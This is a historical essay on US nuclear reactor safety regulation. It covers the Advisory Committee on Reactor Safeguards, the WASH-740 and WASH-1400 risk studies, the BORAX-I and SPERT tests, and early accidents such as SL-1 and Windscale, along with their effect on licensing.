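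People who value the committee like to cite these successes, but they are not typical. When the NRC published more than a thousand of the committee's reports in *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1957-1984* (1985), the committee's chairman, David Ward, wrote in the foreword that some had been landmarks, most had been more mundane, and a few might have been unwise. The committee later developed the first set of numerical safety goals for nuclear plants, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*.

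### The cost in time and money

Companies have complained since the 1950s that the committee repeats the staff's work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has called the committee's reviews lengthy, often redundant and of low safety value. To see how much delay these reviews caused, Bowen and colleagues used licensing records since 2000 to measure the wait between the staff's nearly final safety evaluation and the committee's report. They compared that wait with the time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to its decision.

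| Type of approval | Cases | Total time | Wait for the committee | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit, which approves a location in advance | 6 | 45 months on average | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined license, to build and operate | 8 | 85 months on average | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit, Hermes | 1 | About 24 months | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
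| Construction permit, Hermes 2 | 1 | About 14 months | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

Kairos Power's Hermes and Hermes 2 projects use the same type of reactor. The safety review for the Hermes 2 permit took less time at every stage, which suggests that some of the burden falls on the first project to use a reactor type.

The committee recommended action on only one of the six site permits. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it asked the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the applicant for more analysis, and the review took up between 16 and 24 percent of the total time. The other five reviews produced no recommendations, but nobody knew beforehand which application would have a gap.

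The percentages probably understate the work involved. Many subcommittee meetings took place before the measured wait began, including some of the 22 held on the South Texas project. There are no public figures for the hours that applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings and answering questions. The committee cost $5.4 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Its annual costs average $183,000 to $245,000 per report, but some reports took one or two meetings and others took dozens. The applicants' and staff's own expenses may have been at least as large. Meserve, who co-wrote the study, is a former NRC chairman, so he knows the process well but is not an outsider.

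Despite these gaps, the study suggests that the committee is not responsible for most of the time that licensing takes. But it doesn't show whether the 1961 complaint was justified, because it covers a different period and leaves out routine amendments.

### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. *Executive Order 14300* also required the committee to focus on novel and noteworthy issues but did not specify who would decide which issues qualified.

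The duty Congress imposed in 1957 limited how far the order could go. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, updated in March 2026, lists the committee's minimum functions as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The committee does other work only if the commissioners request it.

The change has already affected older plants. NRC rules require the committee to review every application to extend a reactor's license, usually from 40 years to 60. After the order, the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois, citing the order. Bowen and colleagues object to an agency excusing itself from its own regulations. They agree, though, that most renewals no longer need the committee's review, since the NRC had approved 89 by July 2025 and the process is well established. They would change the rule openly and let the committee review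 a renewal when it saw a reason to.

The debate over new reactors is again about Kennedy's question of who should choose which cases to review. In 1974 the AEC proposed that Congress leave the choice to the commissioners. A year later the NRC proposed leaving it to the committee. Congress adopted neither plan. Recent bills again propose leaving the choice to the regulator, now the NRC, and their supporters reasonably argue that a second plant of an approved design seldom needs a full review.

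Bowen and colleagues would give the committee the final say on whether to decline such reviews. They argue that the commissioners have less technical breadth than the committee and may rely on staff who would prefer to avoid a second opinion. They also cite political pressure on the commissioners: Trump had dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, without cause, and other commissioners had told Congress they feared the same. As of April 2026, Congress had not changed the law, and the committee still had to review every application to build or operate a new power reactor.

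## Calculating an accident that had not happened

The ACRS could tell the AEC whether a reactor seemed safe enough to build, but it could not say what would happen to nearby towns if that judgment was wrong. The Joint Committee wanted to know this in May 1956, when it was considering whether the government should share the cost of a disaster. Willard Libby, who knew more about reactor hazards than the other commissioners, gave the committee some estimates.

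Libby's worst case, as Mazuzan and Walker report it, was a core that burst and released every fission product it had built up in 100 days at full power. At a reactor of 100 thermal megawatts, in an area with 200 to 500 people per square mile, he thought this might kill 20 to 50 people. Even with fairly prompt evacuation, 300 to 500 might receive damaging doses. Property damage would be $50 million to $200 million. He also described a much smaller accident, in which one percent of the fission products escaped from a reactor a tenth the size. Crops would probably be unfit for use over one to five square miles, and 50 to 100 acres would be unusable for about two years without thorough decontamination.

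These figures were easy to misread because Libby had used thermal megawatts, not electric ones. On 13 June Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, sent the Joint Committee new figures that assumed four units of heat for each unit of electricity. A full release from a plant of 100 electric megawatts would cause $130 million to $600 million in damage, and a one percent release $2 million to $8 million. The $600 million was three times the top figure for a senator who had taken Libby's 100 megawatts to mean electricity. For a plant of 200 electric megawatts, the size of the one Commonwealth Edison was planning at Dresden, a full release would cause $180 million to $900 million in damage.

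### From the fuel to the public

In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a full study that would explain its assumptions. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a research center on Long Island that nine universities ran under contract. Kenneth Downes, a Brookhaven engineer, led the team. The commissioners received its report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, in March 1957. Most people call it WASH-740, after its document number.

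The team imagined a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts near a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city. The site's boundary was 2,000 feet from the reactor. The team assumed the accident happened after 180 days of operation, when the fuel's radioactivity was near its peak.

The next task was to follow that radioactivity from the fuel to the public. In outline, the dose a person receives is

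dose = *Q* × *f* × *d* × *h*

where *Q* is the radioactivity in the core, *f* is the fraction that escapes from the plant, *d* is the share of the escaped material that reaches the person, and *h* is the dose from each unit of it. Deaths and injuries then depend on how many people receive more than a lethal or harmful dose. Property losses depend on how much land, water and food the same cloud contaminates, and on the cost of cleaning it up or keeping people away.

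Physicists could calculate *Q* fairly well. By the rule McCullough, Mills and Teller had used in 1955, the imaginary reactor would contain about 100 kilograms of fission products. The next two terms were much harder to calculate. Harold Price and his deputy, Frank Pittman, had written when they planned the study that the researchers could "do little more than make intelligent guesses" about how violently a reactor might burst, which fission products would get out, and how the air would spread them.

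For *f*, the team assumed three releases. In the first, all the fission products left the core but stayed inside the containment. In the second, the containment let out all the gases and iodine and one percent of the strontium (iodine and strontium were the most dangerous biologically). In the third, half of everything in the core escaped. For each release into the open air, the team considered dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, with two assumptions about the size of the particles.

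| What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely in the best conditions | None likely in the best conditions | Cost of evacuation and of land people could not use |
| All the gases and iodine, 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | $0 to $205,000 |
| Half of all fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to about $7 billion |

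The figure of $205,000 is the one Mazuzan and Walker print, but it looks too small beside 13,000 injuries and may be a misprint.

The estimated losses depended most on whether the containment was assumed to hold. If it held, the public's losses were mainly the cost of moving people and closing land. If it failed, the same release could cause anywhere from no deaths to 3,400, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. The range is so wide partly because the team counted people whose dose passed a lethal threshold. A well-diluted cloud might leave everyone just below that threshold, while a more concentrated one would put a whole district above it. Rain, as Libby had explained to the senators, would bring more of the material down near the plant and less farther away.

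Where the team was unsure, it usually chose a pessimistic value. Yet it refused to call $7 billion an upper limit, because it could imagine a worse combination of weather and other conditions. The comparison with Fields's letter suggests that it was right to be careful. If four units of heat produce one of electricity, the Brookhaven reactor would have generated 125 megawatts of electricity, only slightly more than the plant for which Fields had given a maximum of $600 million. Brookhaven's highest estimate was more than eleven times his, even though Fields had assumed that everything escaped and Brookhaven assumed that only half did. No new accident had happened in the nine months between the two estimates, so the difference came from their other assumptions.

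### Odds with no basis in fact

The team also had to estimate how likely such an accident was, and it considered three methods. One was to count past accidents, but reactors had existed only since 1942, and their good record was too short to give a reliable rate. Another was to quantify each factor that might cause or prevent an accident and combine the numbers, but too many of the numbers were missing because engineers still lacked the basic materials data that McCullough listed that year.

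That left the opinions of experts, and some of them refused to give any figures. They thought the calculation was impossible, or worried that a number would make their knowledge look firmer than it was. A few offered rough estimates of the chance per reactor per year:

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Major damage to the core, with no release outside the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
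| Significant release from the vessel, but not from the containment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The experts' estimates of the probability of the accident that could kill thousands of people differed by a factor of 10,000. The team reported the estimates but warned that they had "no demonstrable basis in fact". It concluded that the probability was "exceedingly low", but that nobody knew how low and probably nobody ever would.

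It still did one calculation to put the danger in proportion. With 100 reactors, the experts' highest estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident per reactor per year, and 3,000 deaths in each accident, there would be an average of three deaths a year. In a population of about 150 million, this gave each person a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. With the experts' lowest estimate, the chance would have been 1 in 500 billion. The average is a little misleading, because on the same assumptions the deaths would come from a single accident about every thousand years that killed 3,000 people.

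Strauss took the results to the Joint Committee on 25 March 1957. He emphasized that experts believed major accidents were extremely unlikely. He reported their opinion accurately, but the study gave him no way to show that it was correct.

### The revision the AEC kept back

In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC to update WASH-740 before Congress decided whether to renew the indemnity law. Downes again led the study at Brookhaven. Clifford Beck, the senior scientist on the AEC's regulatory staff, chaired the steering committee that oversaw the work. Some members hoped that seven years of research and better safety equipment would produce less alarming results.

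But plants had grown. Connecticut Yankee was to produce 550 electric megawatts, and the new study assumed a plant producing 1,000, five to ten times the output of the plant in the first study. In the worst case, the core melted, all the emergency equipment failed, and a large hole opened in the containment. Downes defined this case as the most pessimistic one that nobody could show to be false, so any gap in knowledge made the estimated accident more severe.

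AEC officials objected that a study was pointless if it ignored the equipment designed to prevent the accident. Downes replied that the equipment's benefits were unproven or too small to matter, or that the equipment itself might fail. Both sides had a point. A safety system that has never been tested in a real accident may not work, but engineers learn little about a plant as designed by assuming that all its safety systems fail.

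One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The Brookhaven scientists decided to leave casualties out because the numbers were very uncertain and would cause a strong reaction. They estimated property damage at $17 billion and thought significant contamination could cover 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives a figure of 100,000 injuries, but it wrongly describes the revision as a published edition.

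Brookhaven would not estimate probabilities this time, so Beck turned to a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation. The firm used records of 1,500 reactor-years, meaning the years of operation of all the reactors added together. It was 95 percent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor per year. A standard calculation gives the same answer. If the chance were exactly 1 in 500, the probability of 1,500 years without a catastrophe would be

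(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. A higher chance would make the clean record harder still to explain. The firm believed the true chance was much smaller, and its experts' guesses went as low as 1 in a billion, but the record alone could not establish that. To support a limit of 1 in a million in the same way, the industry would have needed about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe.

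By early 1965 the AEC had drafts it did not want to publish. Officials responsible for developing reactors feared that the coal industry and opponents of particular plants would use the damage figures. But a reassuring study would have weakened the argument for renewing the indemnity law. Beck showed the drafts to a safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association, and the committee's members urged him not to release the details.

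One commissioner, John Palfrey, at first wanted to publish the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities because it trusted their safety equipment, while also maintaining that the risk was too great for the companies that built and ran them. He argued that it would look even worse if it also withheld the study. He later gave way. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the AEC since 1961, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. It said, without giving figures, that a major accident had become less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimates.

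That August, David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, asked Palfrey for the new study. Palfrey answered that no new report existed, which was true only in the sense that the AEC had never finished the drafts. Two months later, in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the agency of suppressing them.

The revision became public in 1973, apparently through a leak. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the AEC, made WASH-740 public after somebody leaked it to the group, according to the group's article *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The article identifies the document as the 1957 report, but the AEC had given that report to Congress sixteen years earlier, so the leaked document was probably the revision.

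### Candor or alarm

The first study can look candid. An agency whose job included promoting reactors had told Congress that one of them might kill 3,400 people, and had explained how little anyone knew about the odds. Senator Henry Jackson had already given the best reason for reporting the possible damage at the 1956 hearing, when he told Anderson that a small chance of an accident did not mean the damage would be small, and that someone would have to pay for it. Legislators deciding how much money to set aside needed to know how bad an accident could be, even if nobody could tell them how often to expect one.

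Others made the opposite complaint, that people remembered the casualty figures but not the qualifications. *Time* later wrote that the 1957 example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some of the society's members had complained as early as 1965 that people quoted the study out of context more often than in context.

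The study seems to have done little of this damage at first. The groups that fought reactors in New York and California in the early 1960s rarely mentioned its findings. It became more useful to critics later, when plants were larger and trust in the AEC was lower. Critics then also objected that the revision had been hidden.

The complaint is stronger when the question is whether to build reactors at all. The worst case is not enough to decide that, since a dam or a chemical works may also have a terrible worst case. But even with more care, the Brookhaven team could not have supplied usable odds in 1957. It could give Congress a number without reliable odds or no number at all, and the AEC's experience in 1965 suggests that giving no number did not protect the agency's reputation for long.

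### Chains of failures

Ray and her colleagues wanted a study that would give realistic odds instead of the worst case. By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed a suitable method, fault-tree analysis, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). An analyst starts with a failure, such as emergency cooling that delivers no water, and works backward through the combinations of stuck valves, broken pumps, power losses and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst then uses records of how often individual parts fail to estimate how likely the whole system is to fail.

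In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. Some 60 people and several consultants spent three years and about $4 million on it. The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, after taking over from the AEC.

Rasmussen's team looked for the chains of events that could melt a core. Some began with a broken pipe and a loss of cooling water, and others with a disturbance that forced the reactor to shut down. At each step the team asked whether the next safety system would work. To use invented numbers, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that chain would melt a core once in 100,000 years.

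Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the second is calculated on the assumption that the first failure has happened. An earthquake that breaks the pipe might also cut the power to the pumps. A melted core could likewise cause the containment to fail, but as late as November 1965, experts at one meeting treated the two as unrelated events. By the following June, an ACRS subcommittee was discussing what a mass of molten fuel would do to the building. Rasmussen's team accepted that the containment would eventually fail if the core melted, probably because the fuel would melt through the concrete floor. But the team expected much of the radioactivity to have settled inside the building before that happened, and the soil below to trap most of the rest.

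The team estimated that 100 plants would give each person a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident, a hundred times lower than the figure Brookhaven had derived from its experts' most pessimistic guess. It also concluded that fires, explosions, dam failures and other accidents outside the nuclear industry were about 10,000 times more likely than the plants to kill large numbers of people. Its graphs of this comparison left out cancer deaths years after an accident, because there were no comparable figures for later deaths from other kinds of disaster.

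WASH-1400's worst case was close to the one Brookhaven had calculated in 1957. *All About Meltdowns*, a page by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns on nuclear issues, lists the study's highest figures as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. Plants were much larger by 1975, so the estimate had fallen relative to their size. Still, WASH-1400 was reassuring mostly because it gave very low odds for a disaster of about the same scale.

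Critics therefore focused on whether the probabilities were credible. Rasmussen's team thought they might be five times too high or too low, a narrow margin given that experts' estimates in 1957 had differed by a factor of 10,000. The team had much better data on pumps and valves than Brookhaven had, but it could check its final estimate against only about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, during which no core had melted. Fault trees also cannot include a failure that nobody has thought of, and Teller's trials on paper had the same weakness.

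*Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* gave outsiders more than they had received in 1965. The Union of Concerned Scientists still challenged the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study's achievements and limitations, and Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) delivered their review that September. The criticism was so severe that the commissioners disavowed the study's executive summary, the part most likely to reach the public. The NRC nevertheless uses the study's method today, alongside engineers' judgment.

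## Deliberate tests and early accidents at experimental reactors

Before the Brookhaven team wrote WASH-740 in 1957, engineers had blown up one reactor on purpose and melted fuel in two others by mistake. The claim that the United States licensed reactors "before any major accident" is true only of commercial plants. The fire at Windscale in England in October 1957 and the explosion of the SL-1 reactor in Idaho in January 1961 were serious accidents at government-owned reactors.

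In experiments, engineers could choose a fault, surround the reactor with instruments and compare the result with a prediction. Accidents also exposed faults that engineers had not chosen to test, but investigators sometimes never found out exactly what had happened.

### Blowing up BORAX-I

In the early 1950s, many engineers expected steam bubbles in a reactor core to make the chain reaction erratic. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the AEC's research centers, expected boiling to slow the reaction until it died out, without operators or automatic controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes how he and Walter Zinn of Argonne tested the idea in the Idaho desert from 1953. They put a small reactor called BORAX-I in an open tank, partly below ground, and ran it from a trailer half a mile away.

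Untermyer's idea relied on water being both coolant and moderator. If the fuel gets hot enough to boil the water, steam pushes some of the water out of the core. Fewer neutrons then slow down enough to split uranium easily, so the reaction weakens. Engineers call this a negative steam coefficient.

*Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* (Dietrich, 1955) describes how the operators started the chain reaction at about one watt, with the central control rod partly inserted. Springs then shot the rod out of the core in less than a quarter of a second. The power climbed until the core had made enough steam to stop the surge, and between one and twenty seconds later a timer inserted the other rods. In 1953 the team worked up in steps to surges in which the power multiplied by *e* (about 2.7) every five thousandths of a second. Water flew thirty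 feet into the air and the pressure bent the fuel plates, but the plates reached only about 640°F, well below their melting point.

By 1954 Argonne was planning a larger reactor and could accept losing this one. After discussions with the AEC and the ACRS, the team decided on a final test that would start with cold water and just begin to melt the fuel. Moving the central rod would make each generation of neutrons about 4 percent larger than the one before. The team predicted from the milder tests that the surge would release 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates.

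The wind was unfavorable on 21 July, so the operators waited until the next morning to eject the rod. The surge released about 135 megawatt-seconds and melted most of the fuel. Power briefly reached between 13 and 20 billion watts. The explosion threw a ton of control-rod machinery thirty feet into the air. Zinn shouted to the physicist at the controls to put the rods back in, and the physicist replied, "There's one flying through the air!" The tank was designed for a pressure of 125 pounds per square inch, and the explosion probably produced more than 10,000.

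Theory had predicted the speed of the surge very well. In the formula that McCullough, Mills and Teller published in 1955, *T* = *t* / *k*, the time between neutron generations in BORAX-I was about 0.000065 seconds. The team had calculated that the rod would add about 3.2 percent before steam began to act. Delayed neutrons account for about 0.7 percent of that, which leaves *k* at 0.025. So

*T* = 0.000065 / 0.025 = 0.0026 seconds

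and the best instrument record also gave 2.6 thousandths of a second.

The damage was much harder to predict. In the milder surges, heat had time to spread through the thin fuel plates, so the center of a plate was only a few percent hotter than its surface. In the final test, by Dietrich's account, the center was probably more than twice as hot as the surface. Steam formed only at the surface, so the middle of a plate could melt before the steam stopped the reaction. Dietrich also could not tell whether a chemical reaction between aluminum and water had added to the explosion, though nothing in the results ruled out steam as the only cause.

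Before the final BORAX-I test, the results had suggested that boiling-water reactors might be "inherently" safe, meaning that physical effects would shut them down even if the machinery and the operators failed. The final test showed that this was true only for power surges up to a certain speed. The team could not have found that limit by extrapolating from the tests the reactor survived.

### Which reactors the result covered

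Dietrich thought the principle would apply to any reactor that used water as both coolant and moderator, whether or not the water normally boiled, as long as the designers arranged the core so that steam weakened the reaction. Such reactors included the two types that most American utilities later bought, boiling-water and pressurized-water reactors. One member of the BORAX team was on loan from Commonwealth Edison, which went on to build the boiling-water plant at Dresden.

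The result was not evidence that the sodium-cooled reactor planned for Nebraska or the fast breeder planned near Detroit would be safe, because neither used water in the core. Even the water-cooled power plants used different fuel. BORAX-I had thin plates of highly enriched uranium mixed with aluminum, which pass heat to the water quickly. Power plants came to use pellets of uranium oxide, which pass heat on more slowly but contain a lot of uranium 238. McCullough and colleagues explained that uranium 238 absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. They estimated that in a large reactor this effect would reduce the reaction by about 0.001 percent per degree Celsius, or about 1 percent for a rise of 1,000 degrees. The effect occurs inside the fuel, before any steam forms, and it was very weak in BORAX-I. In that respect the test may have made a runaway in a commercial plant look worse than it would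 be.

In other respects the test was too mild. It began with a sudden power surge in a cold reactor, so it did not show what would happen if a hot core lost its cooling water and kept heating up after shutdown. Dietrich's survey of the site gave no sign that a large fraction of the fission products had left the area, but the core had contained few of them. The final surge had generated only 135 megawatt-seconds of energy, whereas the reactor in WASH-740 would have generated about 7.8 billion before its imagined accident, nearly 60 million times as much. Many of the WASH-740 reactor's fission products would have decayed by then, but it would still have contained vastly more.

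### SPERT

The AEC began its next series of tests because universities wanted their own reactors, and officials needed to know how much excess reactivity to allow in them. Warren Nyer, who worked on the Idaho site, recalled the AEC asking what to do about "all these graduate students mucking around". The Phillips Petroleum Company, a contractor in Idaho, started the first Special Power Excursion Reactor Test, or SPERT, in June 1955. The company ran four SPERT reactors before the program ended in 1970.

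One aim was to fill a gap in the BORAX-I results. Surges that multiplied the power by *e* in about eight thousandths of a second had done little more than bend the fuel plates, but one that took 2.6 thousandths had destroyed the reactor. In November 1962 the SPERT team deliberately destroyed a core of fuel plates to find out how the damage became so much worse between those two speeds.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that the SPERT analysts sent their results and recommendations to the ACRS and the AEC, which were responsible for the licensing requirements for campus reactors and commercial water-moderated ones. The experiments could therefore inform licensing directly, although this does not prove that any particular test changed a rule. Reviewers also had to approve commercial plants while the tests were still going on. The SPERT team destroyed its first core more than two years after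 Yankee received its operating license.

### Six accidents

Between 1952 and 1961, six accidents at research, military and test reactors gave regulators unplanned evidence. The table gives some releases in curies, a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays per second.

| Reactor | Date | What went wrong | Radioactive release | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Chalk River, Canada | 12 December 1952 | Operators' mistakes and faulty shutdown rods caused a power surge that melted fuel | About 10,000 curies in water that flooded the basement, and some gas to the air | None |
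| EBR-I, Idaho | 29 November 1955 | An assistant used the wrong shutdown rod during a test | Enough inside the building to set off alarms | None |
| Windscale Pile 1, England | October 1957 | The core caught fire during a planned heating of its graphite | About 20,000 curies of iodine 131, which drifted over farmland | None at the time; later estimates range from dozens to a few hundred cancers |
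| Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | July 1959 | An organic liquid leaked from a pump into the sodium coolant and blocked its flow | Radioactive gases, some of which reached the air | None known |
| Westinghouse Testing Reactor, Pennsylvania | 3 April 1960 | One fuel element melted during a test with reduced cooling | Fission products throughout the cooling system | None |
| SL-1, Idaho | 3 January 1961 | The central control rod came out too far during maintenance | About 80 curies of iodine 131 outside the building | Three |

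The Westinghouse reactor was privately owned and had an AEC license, so even the licensed industry had had an accident. But the reactor was used to test materials, not to produce electricity for sale, and the accident harmed nobody.

Windscale was the only one of the six to contaminate a wide area. The British government used the reactor to make plutonium for weapons and cooled it with air, which went up a chimney instead of staying inside a containment. Filters at the top caught some of the radioactivity, but the authorities still threw away milk from about 200 square miles of countryside. The direct cause was energy that had built up in the graphite, which had little relevance to American power plants because water-cooled plants used no graphite. The contamination of the milk was more relevant, because any reactor contains iodine 131. Iodine 131 that escapes falls on grass, cows eat the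 grass, and the iodine collects in the thyroids of people who drink the milk.

### Misunderstood orders and unexplained signals

Spoken instructions went wrong at both NRX and EBR-I. At NRX, a supervisor in the basement telephoned the control room and named the wrong button. When the operators tried to shut the reactor down, some of the rods failed to drop.

EBR-I was a small breeder reactor, and Zinn had noticed that under some conditions its chain reaction grew stronger as it heated up. To find out why, he planned to heat the fuel to 500°C. He turned off the coolant flow and disconnected the automatic shutdown, after warning the AEC that this could cause a meltdown. The operators were to stop the reactor at 1,500 kilowatts, or once the reaction was doubling every second. When the order to stop came, an assistant misunderstood it and used a slow control rod instead of the fast one. The operator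 quickly pressed the right button, but the mistake had delayed the shutdown by two seconds, which melted half of the football-sized core.

The investigation solved Zinn's puzzle. The fuel rods had been clamped at both ends, so as they heated unevenly they bent toward the hotter side, which brought the uranium closer together. In 1957 Argonne fitted a new core with spacers to hold the fuel straight. It also built a reactor called TREAT to melt samples of breeder fuel on purpose. In one series of tests, fuel at 970°C suffered little damage, but at 1,000°C the metal covering failed and molten uranium shot out hard enough to damage the fuel next to it.

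The AEC kept the EBR-I meltdown from the public until the news leaked in April 1956. That January, while the meltdown was still secret, the Power Reactor Development Company had applied to build the Fermi plant, a far larger breeder reactor where some of the fuel melted in 1966. People outside the AEC therefore could not consider the most relevant American accident when they first heard about the application. The editor of the trade journal *Nucleonics* told the AEC that it had no authority to withhold information that did not affect national security, and that doing so would undermine public confidence.

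Operators at the Sodium Reactor Experiment and the Westinghouse reactor carried on after a warning they could not explain. Power at the Sodium Reactor Experiment, in California, surged unexpectedly on 13 July 1959. The operators shut the reactor down, restarted it and ran it on and off for almost two more weeks before they discovered that 13 of its 43 fuel elements were damaged.

Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, reconstructed the evening at Westinghouse almost minute by minute. The operators had cut the cooling flow from 15,000 gallons a minute to 5,250 to see when the water would begin to boil. At 8:35 p.m. the power began to fall for no apparent reason, reaching 17 megawatts in about two minutes. The operators pulled out control rods to raise it to about 38 megawatts. The first radiation alarm sounded at 8:40, and four minutes later they shut the reactor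 down. The power had fallen because a fuel element had already failed and steam was blocking its channels, so raising the power made matters worse.

Investigators never proved whether the element failed because it got too little cooling or because its metal layers had separated. Roughly 100 unused elements from the same batch had dozens of defects, and a gap of more than half an inch could have been enough to cause the failure. Tardiff pointed out that better inspection would have cost very little compared with the recovery.

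### SL-1

SL-1 was a prototype of the small power plants the Army wanted for remote bases in the Arctic. It produced 3 thermal megawatts, enough for 200 kilowatts of electricity and some heating. A contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran it for the AEC with a military crew. On the evening of 3 January 1961, after an eleven-day shutdown, three crew members were reconnecting the central control rod to its motor. They had to lift the rod by hand, no more than four inches, but it came up about twenty. The chain reaction could sustain itself once the rod was 14 to 16 inches out.

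One rod affected the reactor so strongly because the designers had wanted a compact core. They had left room for 59 fuel elements and nine control rods but used only 40 elements and five rods. Lifting the central rod alone could start the reactor, and no mechanism stopped anyone from lifting it too far. The crew's training covered the danger, but the written procedure did not mention it.

Steam drove a slug of water up against the lid of the vessel, and the blow lifted the vessel and sheared off its pipes. Two of the men died at once and the third a few hours later. Tardiff gave an early estimate of 300 megawatt-seconds for the energy released. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*, an article on a nuclear industry blog, gives about 140, plus 24 from a chemical reaction between fuel and water. The lower figure is close to the 135 megawatt-seconds of BORAX-I, which had the same kind of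 fuel. Argonne, which had been the main contractor for SL-1, had run the BORAX-I experiment in the same desert six and a half years earlier, and the accident came close to repeating it. Engineers already knew how violent such a surge could be, but nobody had put a stop on the rod.

Nobody knows why the rod came out so far. The Atomic Energy Commission's investigation report, *SL-1 Accident* (1961), gives as the most plausible explanation that the rod stuck and then suddenly came free while someone was pulling hard on it. The evidence was indirect. The five rods had malfunctioned in 84 of about 4,300 recorded movements, including 33 times in the last two months of 1960. Witnesses said the central rod had never given trouble, but the investigators knew of at least one time when it had.

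The investigators were much surer about the state of the reactor. Strips of neutron-absorbing boron had bent and corroded, and pieces had come off. This made the core more reactive and the fuel harder to remove. They concluded that "a prudent operator" would not have kept running the reactor without a thorough review. News of the growing trouble with the rods never reached the AEC.

SL-1 had passed an expert review before it started. After the accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1961) sent the AEC's chairman its March 1958 minutes on the reactor. After that first review, neither the committee nor the licensing staff was required to review SL-1 again. The AEC's Idaho office was supposed to request another review if the design or operation changed significantly. In late 1960 it let the reactor run at up to 4.7 thermal megawatts, more than 50% above its rated power, and decided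 that this was not a significant change. Most formal inspections dealt with radiation protection and industrial safety, and the inspection teams included no reactor engineers. The original review may have been sound, but it could not have detected the core's deterioration two years later.

### What changed in licensing

Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024) links SL-1 to several changes. The AEC immediately surveyed all 47 licensed reactors about their control equipment and shutdown procedures, and tightened the operating limits in some licenses. In June 1961 Commissioner Robert Wilson told the Joint Committee that future reactors would be designed so that moving a single control rod could not start them. He also wanted independent groups to inspect every AEC and licensed reactor periodically, a proposal that addressed the gap in SL-1's oversight.

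The AEC told the managers of its own reactors to allow operation and maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors. Small test reactors needed detailed written procedures. Joe Hensheid, who supervised one in Idaho, remembered two-page procedures growing into thick books and some reactors staying shut for two years. He called SL-1 a "big watershed point" but said that years of meetings without experiments were hard on everyone. The new caution slowed some of the research meant to make reactors safer.

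Emergency planning improved less evenly. Workers at the Idaho site complained that there had been no disaster teams, too few lead caskets and no instruments that could measure the radiation near SL-1. The AEC admitted that its plans had weaknesses and made a film about the response, which commercial plants used for training. Manufacturers raised the range of their instruments. But the licensed industry had not fully learned the lesson by 1966, when the ACRS criticized its emergency planning.

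The Westinghouse accident also led to changes, but only at that reactor. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Reactor Accidents* (1960), the company modified the equipment and operating procedures, AEC staff reviewed the changes, and the company got permission to restart the reactor after five months.

Some improvements came without an accident. Three weeks before SL-1 exploded, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Pool-Type Reactors* (1960) warned that a jammed control rod in some research reactors could lift a fuel element out of the core and then drop it back in, possibly causing a serious accident. At the time, SL-1's operators were getting used to control rods that stuck.

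Containment and distance from towns also came first. The AEC approved Dresden and Indian Point with containments in 1956. The Mazuzan and Walker history traces the first draft of the AEC's siting rules, in early 1959, to commissioners' questions about a plant at Elk River, Minnesota. The AEC accepted weaker protection at some government reactors than at private ones. In 1961 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards repeated an earlier opinion about an uncontained 10-megawatt reactor used for aircraft research. It said the reactor was more dangerous than licensed reactors were generally allowed to be, and that only work essential to national defense could justify running it at that power.

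No document clearly links the accidents at NRX, Windscale or the Sodium Reactor Experiment to any particular American licensing rule. Reviewers knew about these accidents, which may have shaped their judgment. Britain, by contrast, passed a licensing law within two years of Windscale.

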